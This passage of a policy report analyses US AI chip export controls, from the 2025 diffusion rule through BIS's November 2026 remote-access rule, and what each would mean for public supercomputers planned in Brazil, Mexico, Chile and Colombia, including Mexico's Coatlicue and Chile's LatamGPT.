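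The rule opened this status to "all entities" in eligible countries, so a public laboratory could apparently have applied. But the conditions suited a commercial data centre with a large security budget. They included US federal cybersecurity standards with an annual outside audit, windowless server rooms, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The owner also had to vet its staff, account for its chips twice a year and cooperate with BIS audits of its records and facilities.

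For a national laboratory, the reporting requirement might have been harder to accept than the guards. The owner had to give BIS a list of its customers, except where this was illegal or in exceptional circumstances. LNCC, for example, would have had to report the users of Santos Dumont to a foreign agency. The Brazilian state could still have owned a machine under these conditions, but it would have had less control over how the machine was run.

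The owner and its parent entities also had to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in China or the other embargoed countries, and report joint projects with such companies. If BIS had counted the whole government as the parent, the Chinese supercomputer that Brazil later decided to buy could have disqualified the American supercomputer from this route.

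The rule was inconsistent about whether the applicant's government had to be involved. Under one passage, Washington "may" seek assurances from that government before granting the status. Another passage makes the status conditional on an arrangement between the two governments, and allows BIS to revoke the status if either government ends the arrangement.

Companies from the United States or the 18 allies could apply for universal status, a single authorisation to build data centres in almost any country. Companies with this status could put at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside the exempted countries, and at most 7% in any one non-exempted country. US companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. BIS said it would decide on complete applications within 30 days where appropriate, but it wanted 180 days' notice before chips went to a new location.

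The 7% applied to a company's worldwide total, so the largest companies could have installed the most. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 in Brazil, more than Brazil's national cap. It could not have put that many in every country, since three countries at 7% each would use 21 of the 25 percentage points. Brazil and Mexico would have had to compete for these investments with India, the Gulf states and the rest of the middle group.

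Because these chips did not count against the cap, a Latin American ministry could have rented a large amount of computing power within its own country even after the country had reached its limit. The cloud company would have needed BIS's permission to let the ministry train a closed model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, but ordinary use of AI models through the cloud remained unrestricted.

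Mexico has factories that assemble AI servers, largely for customers in the United States. Without an exception, every GPU entering such a factory would have needed a licence and might have counted against Mexico's cap of 790 million TPP, even if the finished server left the country a few weeks later. BIS therefore exempted chips that private companies imported to develop, produce or store AI hardware from both the licence requirement and the national cap. The companies had to record the chips entering and leaving each factory, and could not use them to train AI models.

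This exception could not be used to supply a public supercomputer. It excluded any company that a foreign government controlled, and it covered chips only until they went to their final user. If a factory in Mexico sold a server to a Mexican university, the sale would have been a transfer within the country, which the small-order exception did not allow. The university could have imported the same server from the United States under the small-order exception, but would have needed another authorisation to buy it from the Mexican factory.

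### What Mexico's Coatlicue would have needed

In November 2025, after BIS had withdrawn the rule, Mexico announced the public supercomputer Coatlicue. The science ministry, Secihti (2025), said it would have 14,480 GPUs and take 24 months to develop. The GPU count can be used to test the machine against the rule if one assumes a chip model. The announced speed is less useful because TPP depends on the fastest precision, and the speed was announced without one.

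If all the GPUs were H100s, they would total 14,480 × 15,831, or about 229 million TPP. This is 8.5 times the yearly limit for small orders, so importing them as small orders would have taken Mexico nine calendar years. It is also 29% of the national cap, so a supplier could have applied for an ordinary licence and expected approval unless other buyers had already taken more than 71% of Mexico's allocation.

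H100s date from 2022, however, and a machine due in late 2027 might well use newer chips. Nvidia's GB300 reaches 15,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits without sparsity, according to Lockwood, or 60,000 TPP. For the next generation, Rubin, NVIDIA's *HGX Platform* gives preliminary figures of 35 petaflops at 4 bits and 17.5 at 8 bits. Both come to 140,000 TPP. The same number of GPUs would then count for far more:

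| Chip | TPP per chip | Small-order limit, in chips per year | National cap, in chips | 14,480 chips, in million TPP | Share of the national cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,831 | 1,700 | 49,900 | 229 | 29% |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 450 | 13,200 | 869 | 110% |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 190 | 5,600 | 2,027 | 257% |

With GB300s, Coatlicue alone would have exceeded Mexico's ordinary cap. The government would have needed either a doubled cap, 55% of which the machine would have used, or national validated status for the machine's owner. With Rubin chips, even the doubled cap would have been too small, but validated status would have been enough from the second quarter of 2026, when its limit rose to 2,690 million TPP. Either way, Mexico would probably have had to reach an agreement with Washington.

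The high totals assume that Mexico would buy 14,480 chips, whichever model it chose. If it wanted a fixed amount of computing power instead, about 3,800 GB300s or 1,600 Rubin chips would match the H100 version at low precision. The total would again be 229 million TPP, and an ordinary licence would be enough. At the 64-bit precision used for scientific simulation, however, the GB300 delivers only 1.3 teraflops, about a fiftieth of the H100's 67. TPP does not reflect this difference.

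### What Brazil's planned machines would have needed

The AI supercomputer in Brazil's suspended tender is meant to reach 7,200 petaflops. Because this target is a speed instead of a number of chips, the result depends on the precision at which the speed is measured. The second column below shows 7.2 million teraflops multiplied by the number of bits. These figures assume that the speed is a theoretical peak without sparsity and that the chips score no higher at another precision.

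| Precision of the 7,200 petaflops | Million TPP | Compared with the small-order limit | Share of the national cap | Million TPP if the chips are GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 28.8 | 1.07 times | 3.6% | 28.8 |
| 8 bits | 57.6 | 2.1 times | 7.3% | 86.4 |
| 16 bits | 115.2 | 4.3 times | 14.6% | 172.8 |

The last column is higher in two rows because BIS always used a chip's best score, and the GB300 scores best at 4 bits. Reaching 7,200 petaflops at 8 bits takes 1,440 GB300s, each of which would count as 60,000 TPP. With H100s, the simple calculation holds at both 8 and 16 bits.

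At any of these precisions, an ordinary licence would have been enough, without an agreement with the United States or validated status. The machine would have used less than a quarter of Brazil's cap. The 4-bit version is so close to the limit for small orders that splitting delivery across two years might have avoided the need for a licence. Under the exception, a buyer could have taken most of the machine in December and the rest in January, when a new allowance began. If the 7,200 petaflops included sparsity, the 4-bit version would have been below the limit even if delivered in a single year, at 14.4 million TPP, or 21.6 million with GB300s.

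The older target in Brazil's AI plan, a place among the world's five fastest supercomputers, would also have fitted under the cap, and the budget limited that plan more than the US rule would have. Supercomputers with H100s or the similar H200s reach 55 to 59 teraflops per GPU in the TOP500's 64-bit test, according to Lockwood. To match the 442 petaflops of Japan's Fugaku, which ranked fourth in late 2023, Brazil would have needed about 7,500 to 8,000 of these GPUs, which total 119 to 127 million TPP, or about 16% of the cap.

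## What Latin American governments said about the tiers

The diffusion rule left room for the public computers that Brazil and Mexico later planned, but it ranked both countries below 18 US allies without explanation. A government could have objected to the ranking alone, but none of the four appears to have done so publicly between the rule's announcement on 13 January 2025 and its withdrawal that May.

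Eight web searches in Portuguese found no comment on the rule by a Brazilian official. The evidence for the other countries is thinner. It comes from one search in Spanish on Mexico and one on Chile and Colombia, neither of which covered news archives. Two more searches found no Latin American submission among the public comments BIS invited, but they did not cover the full docket, so one may exist. Governments may also have complained privately.

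### What Brazilian officials talked about instead

On 29 January, two weeks after BIS published the rule, Brazil's science minister, Luciana Santos, met committee heads from the council that had drafted the country's AI plan. MCTI's *Ata da Reunião dos(as) Coordenadores(as) e Relatores(as) das Comissões Temáticas* (2025) records the meeting. None of the four committees raised the US rule in its presentation. Helena Nader, who headed one committee, said Brazil could get the Portuguese-speaking AI that Lula wanted by following the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had invested in "human intelligence". Another committee head, Rafael Lucchesi, spoke of a possible "Pax Sino-Americana" under President Trump. On 9 April, with the rule still pending, Santos (2025) again listed a top-five supercomputer among the plan's goals in slides for Congress.

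Brazil's finance minister, Fernando Haddad, had an opportunity to raise the tiers in early May, when he travelled to California to present planned incentives for data centres to Nvidia, Google and Amazon, according to Mercado&Consumo. On 4 May, 11 days before exporters had to comply with the rule, he met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. By Haddad's account, they discussed tariffs. Brazil then faced a 10% surcharge on its goods and 25% on steel and aluminium, according to The Rio Times' *Haddad Meets Trump's Treasury Chief*. Haddad told Bessent that tariffs on South America made little sense, since the region already bought more from the United States than it sold there (Análisis Urbano, 2025).

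On 12 May, the day before Washington announced the withdrawal of the chip rule, Haddad said the United States should look more generously at Latin America. Marcela Ayres, who reported the interview for Reuters, describes the remark as part of an argument about industrial development, although its timing makes it sound like a reply to the rule. Haddad also said that Lula would not choose between the United States and China, and complained that Brazil imported 60% of its data-centre services, "which makes no sense".

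When officials did discuss access to computing power, they said the obstacle was cost. At a Senate hearing on 21 May, Rubens Caetano of the science ministry said most of the AI start-ups the ministry followed used computers abroad because they could not get capacity in Brazil at a reasonable price. The senator chairing the hearing, Vanderlan Cardoso, put import taxes on data-centre equipment at about 60%, according to the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). In August, finance ministry slides for Congress, *Oportunidades de fomento à Infraestrutura de IA no Brasil* (2025), called Brazil the most expensive place in the world to process data and named taxes on computers as the main cause. The slides also say Brazilian companies were having difficulty getting GPUs, but give no reason and do not mention US export rules.

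BNamericas reported that the tariff dispute with Washington might also make imported GPUs more expensive by weakening the real. Renan Alves Lima, president of Brazil's data-centre association, called for dialogue with the United States because American companies led many of the investments in his industry.

### Mexico, Chile and Colombia

*Biden's administration proposes new rules on exporting AI chips* (Boak and O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press report, named Mexico among the countries that might face limits. Two days later, on 16 January, Mexico's economy secretary, Marcelo Ebrard, objected to US suspicions about China. He rejected the "protectionist narrative" that Mexico was a Chinese "fifth column", according to *The protectionist narrative about China and Mexico* (Opportimes, 2025). However, he used car factories as his example and was defending Mexico's place in North American trade.

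By mid-May, Mexico was preparing to propose closer regional integration in cars, steel and chips in the review of its trade agreement with the United States and Canada, according to a press summary by the public relations firm JeffreyGroup (2025). BIS had exempted chips that private companies imported to build AI servers, which probably removed Mexico's largest commercial reason to object to the tiers.

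No statement from Chile or Colombia came to light. Neither country had a public computer anywhere near the limit for small orders.

Latin American officials could easily have known about the rule, because the region's press covered it on the first day. The coverage emphasized China's objections. Brasil de Fato's *China classifica novas restrições dos EUA às exportações de chips como violação* (2025) quoted the Chinese commerce ministry calling the rule a flagrant violation of international trade rules. In Ecuador, Primicias' *Estados Unidos tendrá nuevas reglas de exportación de microchips de IA* (2025) also led with Beijing's complaint.

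European countries in the same middle group were more vocal. *US announces new restrictions on AI chip exports* (Seow and Jammot, 2025) reported that the European Union expressed "concern" on the day of the announcement. ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal’s chip purchases* reported that Washington was willing to reconsider Portugal's position after the comment period. On 26 March the Czech Confederation of Industry (2025) asked BIS to use its existing country groups instead of the new list of 18. This might have helped Brazil and Mexico, depending on which groups BIS chose, since both were already in parts of Group A.

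News agencies later wrote that the Trump administration had withdrawn the rule partly in response to other countries. AFP's *US reverses Biden-era export controls on advanced AI chips* (2025) referred to governments that said they were "being shut out". There is no evidence that any of the four governments was among them. The most likely explanation for their silence is that the rule did not threaten anything they were about to buy, while tariffs were already costing their exporters money, though no official has given this reason.

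### Who argued the region's case

American companies and their trade associations made most of the arguments that a Latin American government might have made. While the rule was still a draft, a coalition warned in a letter published by SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, that countries in Latin America, Asia and the Middle East could see the caps as a sign that Washington was "thwarting their technological advancement", and that they might then turn to Chinese suppliers.

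The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, said the rule would cede "strategic markets to our competitors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. The association submitted comments to BIS on 15 April (Semiconductor Industry Association (2025)). TechNet (2025), another US technology association, asked the new commerce secretary to review the rule. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and published its statement in Portuguese on its Brazilian blog. These objections were partly commercial, since Nvidia and the associations' members stood to lose sales or face more paperwork.

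The large cloud companies had mixed interests. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the rule might make it easier for Microsoft, Google and Amazon to deploy chips abroad. As universal validated end users, they would have had an advantage over smaller competitors that had to apply for licences.

Brookings, a Washington think tank, said more about Brazil than other analysts did. Its commentary *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) expected cloud companies to favour the largest middle-tier markets, such as India and Brazil. It predicted that even these countries would often be short of chips and that scarcity would raise prices. It also thought Brazil was able to invest in suppliers outside US control.

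### How the objections compare with the rule

The rule's text does not support the claim that the middle group would be shut out. US officials replied that the exception for small orders covered the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders. The Brookings commentary warns that most middle-group countries might be unable to get significant quantities of chips, but it mentions neither this exception nor the ordinary licences available under each country's cap. Its warning is more plausible for commercial data centres like those Haddad was promoting, which could have used up Brazil's cap. Brookings was also right that the limits would affect work other than AI. BIS counted a chip's performance regardless of its use, so a GPU for climate simulation counted as much towards an allowance as one for training a chatbot.

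Nvidia's Ned Finkle argued that the rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure", in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*. Defenders of the rule partly conceded this. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it would make smuggling and remote access harder for US competitors, but he also wanted the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI to stay in the United States or its closest allies. He compared this infrastructure with chips and batteries, industries the United States had spent heavily to bring back.

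Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also gave both reasons, strongly supporting the rule as a way to stop smuggling and to ensure that American firms built the coming infrastructure in America. The company had an interest in the rule, since it competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of chips. The rule's text partly supports Finkle, because a rule aimed only at smuggling would not have needed to make US companies with universal status keep half their AI computing power in the United States.

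The smuggling argument is also weak for Latin America. BIS published no evidence of smuggling through Brazil, Mexico, Chile or Colombia. Patrick reports in *Nvidia denies Latin America role in chip smuggling* that Nvidia's head for the region denied in June 2026 that Latin America had been a route for restricted chips to China. A denial from the seller proves little, but when BIS set the caps, nobody had shown that chips were being smuggled through the region.

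Other critics feared that the rule would drive countries towards China. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, said it pressed them to choose between the United States and China. Sullivan answered that it gave trading partners an incentive to use trusted vendors. Castro's description is accurate for the largest data centres, because a national validated end user had to end its dependence on advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment, but a university that bought a few hundred GPUs under the small-order exception did not. It is harder to tell whether the caps would have increased Chinese sales in Brazil. They never applied, and an official's estimate that Chinese AI models were six to 18 months behind is weak evidence of how many chips China could export.

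The complaint about consultation has more support. Nvidia said the government had drafted the rule in secret. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, replied that her department had "taken pains" to consult US industry and lawmakers, and Sullivan said the administration had considered companies' views over eight months of meetings. Neither answer shows that Washington had consulted the governments of the countries whose chip imports it was about to cap. BIS allowed 120 days for comments, but the deadline was 15 May, the day exporters had to start complying with most of the rule, so a Brazilian submission on the last day could not have changed the rule before it applied. Officials said they could not wait longer because buyers, including China, would have stockpiled chips.

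The four governments seem not to have raised the strongest objection available to them, which was that BIS had not told them what they would have to change to join the 18 countries in the top tier.

### Brazil's argument for sovereignty

Brazil's diplomatic argument about technological dependence was older and broader than the dispute over chips. Lula was already calling for home-grown AI in 2024. At the Senate hearing in May 2025, Caetano presented Brazil's "geopolitical neutrality" as an advantage because it allowed the country to develop AI with any partner. The leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted their statement on AI governance at a summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, after the United States had withdrawn the caps.

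Data often mattered more than hardware in these discussions. In September 2025, Brazilian members of Congress working on an AI law visited Nvidia in California. A cable from Brazil's San Francisco consulate, *Comissão especial sobre IA* (Itamaraty, 2025), records a discussion of data sovereignty, especially for government data, but does not mention US limits on chips. The Nvidia presenter said public data should stay under state control. The visitors also heard that it was a bad bargain to give national data away and later pay heavily for AI trained on it. This argument suited Nvidia, because a state that keeps its data at home needs computers there to process it.

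Hardware is more prominent in *Soberania Digital no Brasil* (Belli, 2026), a discussion paper for the science ministry. The law professor Luca Belli defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and effectively regulate digital technology, and says it does not require self-sufficiency. He lists imported servers and chips among Brazil's critical dependencies, along with foreign cloud services that can lock in customers and bring them under another country's jurisdiction. He warns that others could use such dependencies to coerce Brazil. This warning comes close to an argument about export controls, but the paper appeared a year after the diffusion rule ended, and the views are Belli's own.

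Celso Amorim, Lula's chief foreign policy adviser, told a security conference in Rio in June 2026 that the United States and China led the AI race, not Latin America or Europe, according to The Star's *Latin America and Europe are bystanders in the US-China AI race* (2026). He wanted Brazil to draw capital and technology from both countries and to work through BRICS. Chips came up as one use of rare earths, which Brazil has in large quantities and which he said it should manage for strategic reasons before economic ones. The article also describes US limits on Nvidia's sales to China, but as the reporter's background rather than part of Amorim's argument.

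That August, Lula's government applied the same reasoning to its own purchases, saying its strategy was "not to depend on a single company, technology or country" (The Next Web, 2026).

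## The withdrawal of the tiers and US chip rules since May 2025

For 18 months after the Trump administration withdrew the tiers, public laboratories in Brazil, Mexico, Chile and Colombia could in practice buy advanced American chips without a licence, as they could in 2024. On 19 November 2026, BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Brazil and four countries in Southeast Asia. The requirement does not cover Mexico, Chile or Colombia.

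### How BIS withdrew the diffusion rule

The Commerce Department announced the withdrawal on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying. It told officials not to enforce the rule and promised to replace it later. It argued that the rule stifled innovation, was overly complex and undermined US diplomatic relations, according to *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. None of these reasons was specific to Latin America.

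A press release cannot repeal a regulation, though Crowell & Moring wrote that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had published two versions of its press release. The department "announced" a rescission in the web version but "initiated" one in the PDF. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished. GAO agreed that the repeal was incomplete, but found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under US law, so Commerce had to submit that decision to Congress.

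This mattered little to a university ordering GPUs in 2025. Its supplier needed a licence on paper, but BIS had publicly promised not to enforce the requirement. A repeal would have been more secure, because Commerce could have changed its enforcement policy faster than it could write a new regulation.

The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes. They still covered Chinese-owned companies abroad, including those in Latin America, as BIS reminded exporters on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

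### The warning about Huawei's Ascend chips

BIS published three guidance documents along with the withdrawal. One listed warning signs that a buyer might divert American chips, and another dealt with using such chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. The third concerned Ascend, the AI accelerators that the Chinese company Huawei sells as an alternative to Nvidia's.

The guidance named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Crowell & Moring thought it probably extended to comparable Chinese chips. The guidance rests on General Prohibition 10, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). This provision forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item under US jurisdiction if they know that someone has broken, or is about to break, the export rules in connection with it. A Chinese chip can come under US jurisdiction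 because its designer used American software or its manufacturer used American equipment. If the maker lacked the necessary US licence, a buyer who knows this can also break the rules by using the chip.

BIS softened its warning about Ascend chips. It first announced that using them "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). By 16 May it had published an updated press release, as Akin noted. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises the new wording as saying that using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Ascend models, "risks violating" the controls. A foreign buyer's use of a chip is therefore no longer described as a violation in every case, but depends on how the manufacturer made the particular chip and what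 the buyer knew. The guidance still makes it harder for buyers to claim ignorance, because BIS has now told the whole industry about the problem.

Crowell & Moring read the guidance as binding on people and companies outside the United States. The possible penalties include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges would probably be the greatest threat to a Latin American public laboratory. If BIS denied it those privileges, American companies could no longer send it chips or spare parts, which would soon affect a laboratory with an Nvidia supercomputer.

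BIS does punish foreign companies over Huawei. In June 2026 it fined the German company Bosch about $36 million because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software for Huawei without US licences, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The goods came from Germany, but the subsidiaries had made them with equipment based on American technology. Bosch was a seller, however, and none of the enforcement cases that Miller & Chevalier describe involves a foreign user of Huawei's Ascend chips, so it is hard to say how far BIS would go against one. The guidance is also not a regulation but BIS's interpretation of existing rules, and a court could disagree with it. The question became a practical one when Brazil later decided to buy a Chinese supercomputer.

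### Exporting the "full stack"

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for exporting the "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". An executive order the same month required the Commerce Department to set up an export programme, in which groups of American companies would propose complete packages and the government would help promote and finance them.

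The US had rationed chips to countries like Brazil under the diffusion rule, but through the programme it sought to sell them chips together with American models and cloud services. The programme did not change who needed a licence, so a ministry in Bogotá or Santiago could still order GPUs directly without taking part.

It also offered little to a government that wanted independence. A full package might give a country a working system quickly, but the country would depend on American suppliers for the models and software as well as the chips.

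### The January 2026 chip rule and the 25% tariff

The next two measures were mainly about China. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would deny licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, but it would now consider applications case by case if exporters met a long list of conditions. For example, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the total computing power sent to China and Macau must stay below half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers.

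Latin American buyers still needed no licence for these chips. The rule could have affected their supply by letting Chinese buyers compete for the same chips. Exporters had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders, but they did not have to certify this for Brazilian or Mexican orders. But Chinese demand was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites reports that Chinese customs had stopped clearing H200s.

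President Trump also imposed a 25% tariff on certain AI chips entering the United States, and on products that contain them. It applies within two narrow bands of performance, which Mayer Brown gives in terms of TPP and memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory:

| Band | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Chip that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
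| Second | 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | AMD MI325X |

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, but its memory is too slow for the first band. Nvidia's newer GB300, at 60,000 TPP, is far above both bands. The tariff therefore does not cover most of the chips a government planning a new supercomputer in 2026 would want.

An H200 incurs the tariff only when it enters the United States. This includes servers that pass through an American warehouse on their way to a foreign customer, but not those shipped directly from Taiwan or France to Brazil. The exemptions cover chips for large US data centres, repairs and research in the United States, start-ups, consumer and industrial uses outside data centres, and the American public sector. A public laboratory in Latin America does not clearly fit any of them. Mexican factories that assemble AI servers can use the exemption for US data centres, but only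 for sites with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work.

### The abandoned replacement

In early 2026 the press reported on draft rules that would again have required licences for AI chips worldwide. Commerce denied that it was returning to the old system. On 26 February BIS sent the White House a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" for review, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News. In the government's regulatory agenda, BIS had said the planned rule would repeal parts of the diffusion rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad.

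BIS did not publish the rule it withdrew, so it is unclear how closely the rule matched the reported drafts or how it would have treated Latin America. Nothing changed for buyers in the region. Miller & Chevalier reported that BIS still planned to repeal the diffusion rule by the end of September 2026, but BIS missed that date too.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November, and it took effect on November 19. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The rule repealed most of the diffusion rule, 22 months after the Biden administration published it.

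It also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. BIS says these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

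BIS did not explain why it chose Brazil, according to The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026). The newsletter's most likely explanation is a data centre that developers are building at the port of Pecém, in the north-east, for TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. This is plausible, but it is a journalist's inference. If it is correct, Brazil's public laboratories need licences because of an unrelated private project.

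The older controls might not have covered such a project. They applied if a Chinese company owned the data centre, but a Brazilian company could have bought the chips and rented them to a Chinese customer. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export (the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

The November rule narrows this gap everywhere. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s) to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries. Data centres that share their workload count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Owners already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to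 obtain a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. This might cover much of TikTok's work, but the separate licence requirement for Brazil still applies.

Few public computers in the region could reach the limit. The Nvidia GPUs in Santos Dumont amount to about half of it, so LNCC could rent all of them to a Chinese company without needing a licence on this ground. The operator of a much larger machine would need to check its customers if it sold spare capacity. The rule also covers changes in use after delivery, so an owner could not import the chips for domestic research and later switch them to Chinese customers without a licence.

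#### What BIS kept from the diffusion rule

BIS kept two parts of the diffusion rule. The first is the worldwide reach of the provision on foreign-made chips, according to Morrison Foerster. Brazil therefore cannot avoid the new requirement by ordering Nvidia chips through a French company such as Eviden.

The second is the exception for private manufacturers, which lets them import chips to build AI hardware. A Brazilian company that assembles servers may be able to use it. But the new requirement also covers transfers within Brazil, so the company would apparently need a licence before it delivered a finished server to a public university. A laboratory would apparently also need one to pass its used GPUs on to another institution.

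BIS removed a number of other exceptions, which may include the one in the diffusion rule that would have let one buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. If so, a small Brazilian research group is worse off than it would have been under that rule, since it needs a licence for even a single server of advanced chips. A buyer of a very large machine might be better off, because BIS's summary of the new rule mentions no national cap. The summary also doesn't mention whether BIS will presume approval for Brazilian applications. That could matter more than the licence requirement itself, because a strict review could stop a purchase, while a presumption of approval would mostly mean paperwork and delay.

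#### Brazil's plans to design its own chips

The rule may also complicate Brazil's plan to develop AI accelerators. Since January 2025, manufacturers of advanced chips have had to presume that a customer's design is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or BIS has approved the designer. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips, as Brazil now does.

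A Brazilian team could still design a chip, but a company such as TSMC might need a US licence to make it with an advanced manufacturing process and ship it to Brazil. The requirement applies only to advanced processes, so simpler chips might not need a licence.

### Who needs a licence in December 2026

The answer now depends on the country and the owner:

| Buyer of several thousand current Nvidia or AMD data-centre chips | Licence? |
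|---|---|
| Public laboratory in Brazil | Yes |
| American cloud company in Brazil | Generally no, but the exporter must report the sale |
| Public laboratory in Mexico, Chile or Colombia | Generally no |
| Chinese-owned company in any of the four countries | Yes |

The November rule restored the 2023 licence requirement for Group D countries, according to Morrison Foerster. Mexico, Chile and Colombia were not in Group D in November 2024, and Miller & Chevalier mention no change to their status up to mid-2026. A Mexican laboratory could therefore order several thousand GB300s, or all 14,480 GPUs the government has announced for Coatlicue, without a licence under the chip rules. It would still have to avoid blacklisted companies and military uses, and stay within the limit on computing power for Chinese customers.

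In September 2025 BIS expanded its blacklist to cover any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, then suspended the change during trade talks with China. According to Miller & Chevalier, the suspension was to end on 10 November 2026 unless BIS extended it. If the rule returns, it could affect a public supercomputer whose builder or major partner has a listed Chinese shareholder.

In Brazil, the exemption for American companies makes it easier for a ministry to rent GPUs than to buy them. A supplier selling GPUs to the ministry has to apply for a US export licence, but an American cloud company can import the same GPUs to São Paulo without one and rent them to the ministry. Brazil's government would prefer publicly owned machines, partly because it wants to depend less on such companies.

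It is unclear whether any Latin American government has signed an agreement with Washington on chips or AI. Miller & Chevalier mention none in their review of US export controls, though they report a July 2026 rule that improved the treatment of the United Arab Emirates. The omission is weak evidence that none exists, because the firm was reviewing regulations rather than diplomatic agreements. A deal would be most useful to Brazil, but BIS's summary of the November rule explains how countries can join the list but not how they can leave it. Brazil has until 19 January 2027 to raise this in the public comments.

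## Compute plans in Chile and Colombia

Chile and Colombia have planned much smaller AI computers than Brazil, and the November 2026 licence requirement does not cover either country. Chile has funded university machines and a regional language model, while Colombia's largest project is a group of data centres for a state cloud.

### Chile's AI policy and university computers

Chile's science ministry updated the national AI policy in May 2024, eight months before the United States announced the diffusion rule. The policy treats computing infrastructure, like data and trained people, as a condition for developing AI. Corfo, the state development agency, later offered about $7 million for a national supercomputing service specialising in AI.

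A group led by the University of Chile won the grant with a proposal for a Supercomputing Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, or SCAI-Lab, according to CMM's *U. of Chile together with 64 institutions join forces to boost AI*. Its partners include the Catholic University, the universities of Concepción and Tarapacá, the academic network REUNA and the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA). The laboratory is meant to build and manage a supercomputer for the whole country. It is unclear whether the laboratory had installed any equipment by December 2026. At a rough market price of $40,000 per Nvidia H200, including its share of the server and network, the whole grant would buy about 175 of them.

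Chile already has Leftraru 2, the newer part of the NLHPC's supercomputer at the University of Chile. Lenovo, a Chinese company, made the servers, and AMD, an American one, designed the processors and GPUs. CMM's *AMD and the NLHPC drive a new era of public supercomputing* describes 27 servers for ordinary calculations and two more with six MI210 GPUs each. An MI210 reaches 181 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 2,900. The 12 GPUs have about the same combined TPP as two H100s, and were probably too weak to need a licence even under the diffusion rule.

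Chile also published a national data centre plan in December 2024. It mainly covers where private companies can build data centres, how they get permits, and how much water and electricity their sites use. More private data centres would let Chilean researchers rent computing power closer to home, but would not give them a public machine.

In October 2026, Chile ranked first for the fourth time in the Latin American AI index, which CENIA compiles with a United Nations commission, but it had only 2.1% of the region's GPUs (Nogales, 2026, *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA*). Chile has about 3% of the region's population.

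### LatamGPT

CENIA leads development of LatamGPT, an open language model trained on Latin American material. Work began in 2023. The developers collected more than eight terabytes of data from across the region and Spain, and Brazil supplied more documents than any other country. According to Digital Watch's *Latam-GPT signals new AI ambition in Latin America*, President Gabriel Boric, who presented the model in early 2026, said it would help preserve cultural identity and give Latin America a more active part in developing the technology.

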